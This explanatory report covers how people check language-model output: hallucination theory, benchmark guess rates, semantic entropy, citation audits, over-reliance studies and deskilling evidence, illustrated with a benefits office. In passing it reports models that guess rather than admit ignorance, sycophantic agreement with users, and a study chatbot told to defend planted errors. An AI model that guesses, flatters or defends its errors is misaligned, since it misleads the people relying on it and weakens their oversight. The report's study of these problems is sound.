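Even a measured ability can depend on the software around the model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar environments, with special software that was unavailable to rival developers. With the benchmark's standard software, it scored 62.7 per cent. An office that buys a model because of its published score and connects it to its own case-management system is in effect using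 an untested combination.

### The gulf of envisioning

Sometimes the difficulty starts with the request. As Ziems and colleagues explain, interface designers have long distinguished two gulfs between people and machines. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make a machine do something, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of interpreting the result. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) adds a third, the difficulty of writing a prompt that will produce a good output.

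Systems can be described along three dimensions: how specific the user's intention is, how flexible the system's functions are, and how far the input determines the output. A calculator has fixed functions, and the input 7 × 8 has only one correct output. A chatbot will attempt almost any task, and Ziems and colleagues report that people consistently give it too little detail.

Users may not know in detail what they want. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI*, point out that people don't always have a clear intention to express in any form, and that intentions change as they work. More buttons and settings would not necessarily help, because too much control overwhelms users.

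A checker needs a standard to judge an answer against. A manager might ask for "a clear, polite refusal letter" and receive one that meets the request but doesn't tell the applicant the deadline for appeals. Weisz and colleagues distinguish two ways an output can be imperfect: it may contain an error, or it may not be what the user wanted. A colleague with access to the file can find errors, but only the manager can judge whether the letter is what they wanted, and perhaps only after seeing a draft that isn't.

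### When is a check worth its cost?

Length multiplies the opportunities for error. If a text makes n independent claims and each has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that the text contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^n

With 20 claims per letter and an error rate of 3 per cent per claim, 46 per cent of letters would be flawed. To bring that share down to 5 per cent, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.26 per cent.

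Errors are rarely independent. A misread bonus makes the stated income wrong, which in turn makes the comparison with the limit and the decision wrong. When errors cluster like this, fewer letters contain errors, but the average stays at 0.6 wrong claims per letter, so the letters with errors contain more of them.

Not every flaw justifies a search. Let p be the probability that a draft contains a serious error, d the probability that a check finds and corrects it, L the loss the error would cause, and c the cost of the check. Ignoring correct drafts that the check makes worse, it is worth doing if

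c < p × d × L

In a hypothetical example, checking a drafted letter takes fifteen minutes of a caseworker's time and costs €10, a wrongful refusal costs the applicant €1,200 before an appeal corrects it, and a check catches 60 per cent of wrong drafts. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, each check prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × €1,200 = €36, well above its cost. If a better model reduces the share to 1 per cent, the expected loss prevented falls to €7.20, and checking every letter costs more than it saves, even though a wrongful refusal still costs the applicant who receives it €1,200.

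The office could make checks cheaper by adding links from the letter to the payslip, which might cut each check to one minute and its cost to about 67 cents. Or it could check only the drafts most likely to be wrong. If some signal picked out a fifth of the drafts, and that fifth contained 70 per cent of the errors, 3.5 per cent of the flagged drafts would be wrong. Checking a flagged draft would prevent an expected loss of €25.20, compared with €2.70 for an unflagged one.

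The inequality doesn't specify whose loss counts. The office pays the €10 but the applicant loses the €1,200, so an office that looks only at its own budget will check far too little. The €1,200 also understates the loss if the missed payments lead to an eviction.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is false or invented content that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. The misread bonus is intrinsic, and a caseworker can find it by comparing the letter with the file. To check for an extrinsic hallucination, such as an invented court ruling, the caseworker has to search outside the file for something that may not exist.

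Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading the numbers as day and month), but his birthday is in the autumn. Their paper explains such errors in two parts, one for each main stage of training.

The first part concerns pre-training. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements are valid and half are random errors, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take the test if the tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that does badly on this test must also generate errors of its own:

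err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_IIV is the share of test statements it misclassifies. The numbers of valid and erroneous statements are |V| and |E|, and δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after pre-training. A birthday question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is tiny. If the model misclassifies 10 per cent of statements about birthdays, nearly 20 per cent of the ones it generates will be wrong.

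Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays occur exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. The reasoning is related to a method for estimating how much remains unseen, by which a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see many new ones.

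*Innovation* (2026), a later paper in the same tradition, explains that the theory behind this result originally used an odd definition of a fact, which was any statement that the source documents could contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all the training text is correct, so a false statement can't have come from it. Real training text contains errors, which they expect to make matters worse.

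None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot, since a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. Later training fails to teach models to admit ignorance more often because most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Training models to do well on such tests encourages guessing, just as an exam without penalties for wrong answers encourages students to guess when they don't know the answer.

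If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining to answer earns zero, then a model with a probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average by guessing. Guessing therefore scores better than declining whenever p is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. With a penalty of one point, guessing helps only if the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with a penalty of nine points, only if it is more than 90 per cent likely. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty. They argue that a few special hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

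The account explains invented birthdays and dissertations better than the error in the benefits letter. There, the payslip was in the prompt, so the model wasn't missing a rare fact. Kalai and colleagues also cover such cases, but attribute them to a model that has learned a pattern badly. A model that says "I don't know" more often might still make these errors, because it may have no indication that it doesn't know the answer.

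### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions with open answers. They cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

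The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, so "guess rate" would be a better name.

In October 2026 the guess rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort, and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November Artificial Analysis reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

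Opus 5.5 answered about 65 per cent of the questions correctly and 17 per cent incorrectly, so the 50 per cent figure does not mean that half of its answers were wrong. These percentages are inferred from that figure and the model's net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, was right on about 59 per cent and wrong on 5 per cent. Leaving partial answers aside, about 21 per cent of Opus 5.5's answers were wrong, compared with about 7 per cent of Carbon's. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, but a caseworker who has to decide whether to believe an answer would be safer with Carbon.

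A model that knows very little can also have a low guess rate. In an earlier set of results on the firm's *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. A model that declines nearly every hard question will do well on this measure but be of little use.

Guess rates have fallen sharply. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, with 53 per cent accuracy and a guess rate of 88 per cent. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* interpreted that guess rate as overconfidence. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis measured a drop from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable. But a fall this large, with no loss of accuracy, supports Kalai and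 colleagues' view that much guessing is a habit that training can change.

Developers' own figures can look very different. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2 per cent, and briefly 2 per cent. Different denominators can explain part of such a gap. If a model answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 40 and declines 40, its hallucination rate is 4 per cent of all questions but 50 per cent by Artificial Analysis's definition. A buyer who sees only the percentage can't tell which definition was used.

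### Signals that can direct a check

Since guessing leaves no trace in fluent prose, a selective check needs some other sign of trouble. The simplest is a confidence score, which is useful only if it means something. Calibration is the match between confidence and actual accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence q,

P(correct | confidence = q) = q

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level.

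Good calibration alone isn't enough to help a caseworker choose which drafts to check. If 95 per cent of drafts are right and the model gives every one a confidence of 95 per cent, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for this purpose. The scores also have to differ between right and wrong drafts, which even poorly calibrated scores can do. If wrong drafts usually score 90 per cent and right ones 99, the office can check the lowest-scoring ones first, even though both numbers are too high.

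Confidence scores can be taken from the probabilities that a model computes for each token, but these measure confidence in a wording rather than in the fact it expresses. A model may assign nearly all its probability to one date but split it between "1 April" and "April 1st", so that each wording gets a lower score. Weisz and colleagues warn that a model's confidence scores may not indicate the quality of its output. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals in models' activations that predict accuracy, but outside users of commercial chatbots can't read those activations.

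Anyone can compare repeated answers, however. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much they disagree in meaning. The software asks the same question several times, uses a language model to group answers that imply each other, and calculates

H = − Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is

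−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differ. The three wrong birthdays would score ln 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three answers. A system with this check could have withheld the answer or sent it to a person.

The method detects inconsistency, so it can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If the benefits model treats the bonus as monthly income in all ten runs, the entropy is 0 and the letter looks as safe as a correct one. The word "DEEPSEEK" contains one D, so all ten answers to that question were wrong. But there were only two different answers, so the entropy could be at most 0.69. That is lower than in the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, where the majority might well be right.

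Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. "Name a reason for refusing this claim" may have four correct answers, and a model that gives each of them in turn will have high entropy. The measure therefore works best on narrow factual questions. To apply it to a letter, the software has to break the text into statements and turn each into a question. Twenty statements with ten answers each take 200 extra runs of the model, which is still likely to cost less than fifteen minutes of a caseworker's time.

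An office can add checks that don't depend on the model's confidence. Weisz and colleagues mention compiler errors for code and toxicity calculations for new molecules. For a benefits letter, ordinary software could flag any monthly income that differs by more than a fifth from the previous month's. This rule would catch many misread bonuses, including those the model misreads every time. A good signal helps only if people act on it, which depends partly on how the interface displays it.

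### Citations

With a citation, a caseworker who doubts a statement about tenancy law can open the cited page and see whether it supports the statement, instead of having to find the relevant rule. They still need to check that the source exists, which takes seconds, that it says what the model attributes to it, which requires reading, and that it is reliable and up to date, which may require expertise. Ziems and colleagues note that making sure cited sources are correct and relevant remains a serious technical problem.

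In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study in which journalists assessed AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The data site Voronoi reports that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45 per cent of cases. That figure includes faults unrelated to citations, while 31 per cent of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.

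A medical audit by Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Nature Communications* (2025), tested more directly whether sources support the claims. The researchers asked seven models 800 medical questions and used an automated system to compare the models' statements with their cited sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of the statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. If the failures had been independent, only 24 per cent of four-statement answers would have been fully supported. The actual share was over half, which suggests that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer has good reason to check the rest.

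Both audits tested models that are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better. An unsupported statement can still be true. For example, a model may state a correct dose but cite a page that doesn't mention it. The reader then has to search for a source from scratch after spending time on the wrong page.

A citation also has to be precise, since a link to a 40-page file saves the caseworker almost no work. Even with a link to the exact line of the payslip, the caseworker may miss the misread bonus if the amount is right and they don't notice the word "annual" beside it.

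## When do people rely too much on language models?

A caseworker may approve a letter with the wrong income because they never noticed the word "annual", or because they noticed it and assumed the model had dealt with it. Researchers usually count both as over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output, as when a caseworker replaces a correct figure with a wrong one. Automation bias, which the AI Act expects overseers to be aware of, can make people disregard information that contradicts a machine's recommendation. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

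Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the adviser's plan because it seems the best one available. Asking caseworkers in a survey whether they trust the model therefore can't establish whether they rely on it too much.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers first need to know what a person would have answered without the model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. If the first answer already matches the advice, the second reveals nothing about reliance, so they leave those cases out. The remaining cases give two rates:

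- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong adopts correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a person who was right rejects wrong advice.

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person then sees the model's answers and can revise their own.

| Before the person sees the advice | Questions | Correct after revision |
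|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 27 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 |

The person adopts 27 of 30 correct suggestions, so RAIR is 90 per cent, and resists 4 of 10 wrong ones, so RSR is 40 per cent. The person alone would score 60 and the model alone 80. Together they score 81, and with perfect reliance they would score 90.

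If nothing changes where the two agree, the pair beats the model alone only when

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA is the number of questions on which the person was right and the advice was wrong, and CA is the number on which the person was wrong and the advice was right. Here the person corrects 0.4 × 10 = 4 of the model's errors and rejects 0.1 × 30 = 3 of its correct answers, and so gets one more question right than the model. The person can therefore follow most of the wrong advice and still do better than the model.

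The amount of over-reliance in this example depends on the definition. The person ends up with the model's wrong answer on 16 of the 20 questions it got wrong, or 80 per cent, but would have been wrong anyway on ten of those 16. Schemmer and colleagues count only the questions the person would have answered correctly alone, and the person gave up the correct answer on 6 of those 10. They consider the difference ethically important because misleading someone who was right is worse than failing to help someone who was wrong.

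They tried the method on 199 people, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict adopted correct advice in 30 per cent of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72 per cent, so under-reliance was the bigger problem. The set-up may have encouraged this, because people tend to stick to an answer they have committed to, and the researchers had picked reviews on which the AI was right only half the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people adopted 39 per cent of the correct advice, with no significant change in how often they resisted wrong advice.

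The overall share of appropriate decisions can rise even when people get no better at spotting wrong advice. If advice is mostly right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise that share. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People can also follow more correct advice while becoming worse at resisting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted more correct advice than those who saw only which features mattered, but they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people without examples.

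Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds three main views and little research on whether any of them is valid across different fields. Reliance percentages from different experiments are therefore rarely comparable.

### How accurate do people think models are?

People can rely on a model sensibly only if they have some idea of when it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge this. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities that users don't normally see.

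The study used a statistic called AUC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained a good deal of information about their errors that readers could not get from the text.

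Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest. Some of this may be due to the choice of questions, which the researchers spread over all levels of model confidence. The models therefore got only 50 to 63 per cent right, and anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have overestimated them. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the AUC result, because general optimism raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

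People had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, but the extra text did not help them spot errors. In a second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, the typical long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had between 24 and 34. Participants' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

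Participants were much less confident when an answer began "I am not sure", which suggests that people can use an honest signal of uncertainty when they get one. The models in the experiment are old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current ones. The effect of length is more likely to persist because it comes from how people read.

People can misjudge both a model's conclusions and their own. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants used model explanations or retrieved passages to decide whether claims were true. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their verdicts were wrong.

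### What happens when the advice is wrong?

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects professionals from relying too much on language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

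About 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered unchanged recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases.

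The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference could be a benefit from good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without any advice.

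Experience reduces overreliance on AI suggestions but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The suggestions were ratings rather than paragraphs of text, so automation bias this strong can occur without a fluent chatbot.

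These studies measured only people's final decisions. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did before reaching them. The 77 participants, from two universities, used a chatbot based on GPT-4 whose answers contained errors planted by the researchers. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The software logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and the researchers looked for behaviour associated with keeping more of the errors.

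In the trip-planning task, participants who relied heavily on the chatbot pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited it. The others pasted one to three times and sometimes corrected the result. People who relied little on the chatbot also tended to read the task carefully before asking it anything. In the ranking task, they read its answer once and then worked through the items themselves, while those who relied on it heavily went back to it for each item.

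Nine participants in the heavily reliant group paused for a long time, apparently because something seemed wrong, and then asked the chatbot about it. One reported discussing the disagreement until "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it again was not a reliable way to check its answer. A caseworker who questions the income figure and gets a confident explanation is in much the same position unless they check the payslip.

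The study doesn't show that rapid pasting causes over-reliance, or how common over-reliance is outside a laboratory. Participants had 15 minutes per task and instructions to use the chatbot, both of which encourage people to accept what it writes. Liu and colleagues also say they have too little data to predict over-reliance from behaviour. The benefits office could use such logs to decide which letters to check again, but it would be unfair to discipline a caseworker based on them.

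### Why do people accept wrong answers?

Fluent prose is a commonly suspected cause of overreliance. A person who writes clearly about housing law has usually studied it, so readers may treat clarity as a sign of knowledge even when a model wrote the text. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research that found people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

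The evidence on style is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found strong effects of length and expressed certainty, but *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

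Training may encourage language models to write in ways that mislead people. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that because people prefer longer, more detailed explanations, training on human feedback teaches models to write them, even when the answer doesn't deserve the confidence such explanations inspire. They did not test this hypothesis.

Human feedback may also contribute to sycophancy, a model's tendency to write what the user wants to read rather than what is accurate. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) cites research in which models agreed with people's opinions regardless of content. It warns of a vicious circle in which users ask questions based on their existing beliefs and get selective answers that support them. If the caseworker asks, "This applicant is over the limit, isn't she?", a sycophantic model is more likely to say that she is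 than if the question were neutral.

A little probability shows how much this weakens a second opinion. Suppose a caseworker is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and consults a model that is independently right on 90 per cent. If the two agree, the probability that they are right is

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97 per cent

Now suppose the model simply repeats the caseworker's view half the time. It then agrees with 95 per cent of the caseworker's right answers and 55 per cent of the wrong ones, so the probability is only

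0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55) ≈ 87 per cent

A caseworker who doesn't know about the sycophancy would expect about 3 mistakes in every 100 answers that the model confirms, but about 13 would be wrong. RAIR and RSR can't measure this harm because they leave out every case in which the advice matches the person's first answer. People may also be least careful in those cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less.

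Tight deadlines push people to accept answers quickly, and Liu and colleagues note that this happens even without AI. But more time alone is not enough to solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the time people spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.099). A caseworker given ten more minutes with the draft letter would probably achieve little by rereading the letter instead of the file.

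*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. This can be sensible, since checking may be more trouble than the error it would prevent. But the difficulty of checking a statement is not necessarily related to the risk of accepting it. For example, an obscure point of immigration law may be both the hardest statement in a letter to verify and the most likely to be wrong.

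Expertise makes a model's answers easier to check, but people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the answer. According to *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, people are reliably safe from a misleading answer only if they already know the correct one. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, worry especially about professionals who stray into neighbouring fields. A benefits caseworker, for example, may feel competent to judge a paragraph on immigration status because the vocabulary is familiar. Yang and Ma's pilot tested how models respond to different user profiles, not how professionals behave, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

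Some of the same features can also lead people to reject good advice. A user who gets different answers to the same question may conclude that the model is unreliable and stop using it, even for tasks it does well. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. An office can therefore have both problems, with one caseworker approving everything and another redoing every letter by hand.

### Do people lose their skills?

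Relying on a model could also weaken the knowledge people need to catch its mistakes. If caseworkers stop calculating incomes themselves, they may become less able to notice a wrong figure, and their RSR would fall even though the model had not changed. The evidence for this varies considerably in quality.

Surveys provide the weakest evidence of overreliance. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't establish that AI reduced anyone's ability. Someone who thinks less about a routine email may be saving effort for something harder. In medicine, *Large language models in emergency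 medicine education* finds that warnings about accepting model output too soon come from viewpoint and survey-based papers.

A much-discussed laboratory study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. The chatbot group showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and many had trouble quoting from the essays they had just written. Some of this memory loss is to be expected, since people remember less of a text they didn't fully write. The study is too small and short to show a lasting loss of skill.

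Field data are more worrying. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had access. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided that loss. This is good evidence that a chatbot can keep people from learning a skill, at least when it does the exercises for them.

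A study of a different kind of AI suggests that experts can lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 patients at four Polish centres whose doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, either before or after the centres introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall. The software marks images rather than writing text, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

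The Turkish experiment is probably the better guide for the benefits office. A caseworker with 20 years' experience may keep a good sense of what a monthly income should look like, but a new colleague who has only approved the model's calculations may never develop that sense. In time, the office could have nobody left who can check the model's calculations.

### What if the model is better than its user?

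As models improve, a person who thinks independently becomes less likely to do better than one who relies on the model, though most warnings about over-reliance assume otherwise. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 and others used only conventional resources. Among the 50 participants, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it, so those with access could have gained far more from it than they did.

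That model is now several generations old, and the results of such trials have become more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work that suggests larger benefits when physicians get training or a workflow built around collaboration. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues start from the premise that models diagnose at an expert level, and ask how to fit the models into physicians' work.

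The same pattern appeared across many tasks even before chatbots were common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

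In one experiment in that analysis, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. On another task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues' inequality suggests that the losses reflect too little reliance on the AI rather than too much. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with them, a person and an AI together can score below the AI alone only if the person rejects more correct advice than wrong advice. In the hotel task, people would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

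In *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers generative AI, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's own performance, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The team checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the experiments differ so much that the average can't predict what would happen in a particular office. But the new analysis shares almost no studies with the old one, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the problem did not disappear with newer AI.

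Suppose that the model in the earlier example improves from 80 correct answers to 95, and the person still gets 60 right. Both are now right on 58 questions, only the model on 37, only the person on 2, and neither on 3. If RAIR stays at 90 per cent and RSR at 40, the pair will score about 92, which is 3 points worse than the model alone, although the same rates improved on the weaker model's score. Even a person who resisted all the wrong advice would have to adopt nearly 95 per cent of the correct advice to match the model.

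A falling RSR is therefore not always a bad sign, and an office should report both rates together with the number of cases behind them. With a model this accurate, RSR depends on only 2 questions in 100, so estimating it well takes thousands of ordinary cases. Planting errors is quicker but changes the conditions. In the Pakistani trial, half of the flawed group's recommendations contained errors. People who notice that many may become more suspicious than they would be at work, where they might see one error a week and stop looking.

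The rates also don't reflect how serious each mistake is. With the improved model, the person corrects 0.8 errors per 100 questions and introduces 3.7. Their involvement still reduces total harm if the errors they correct are, on average, more than 4.6 times as harmful as the ones they introduce. That is quite possible if they catch wrongful refusals that would lead to evictions and introduce small errors in the weekly amount. Where the law requires a person to make the decision, the model cannot decide alone, so the useful comparison is between that person's decisions with and without the model.

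A high average score does not justify accepting every answer either. In the medical trials, someone had already written up the cases, whereas a doctor has to find out which facts matter. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can predict, from systematic errors, which follow a pattern. If all the errors are random, it is best to always follow the more accurate of the person and the model. If some are systematic, the person can override the model where it is weak. Suppose 5 of the 100 questions concern irregular income, and the model gets 2 of them right and the person 4. A caseworker who used their own judgement on those 5 and accepted the model's answers to the other 95 would raise the score from 95 to 97, the most the pair could achieve. The caseworker would need a record of the model's past errors and the discipline not to override the other 95 answers.

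## Which interface designs help people judge a model's answers?

If a caseworker knew which five of a hundred answers to doubt, they could check those and accept the rest. Designers have tried to help users identify doubtful answers by showing explanations, links to sources or statements of uncertainty next to each answer. Others have added steps that make users think before they accept an answer. A good design should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, and take less time than doing the work by hand. Most designs achieve one of these aims at the expense of another.

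### Explanations

Chatbots usually follow an answer with a paragraph of details meant to justify it, even when nobody asks for an explanation. In theory, users should notice when the details are wrong or don't support the answer.

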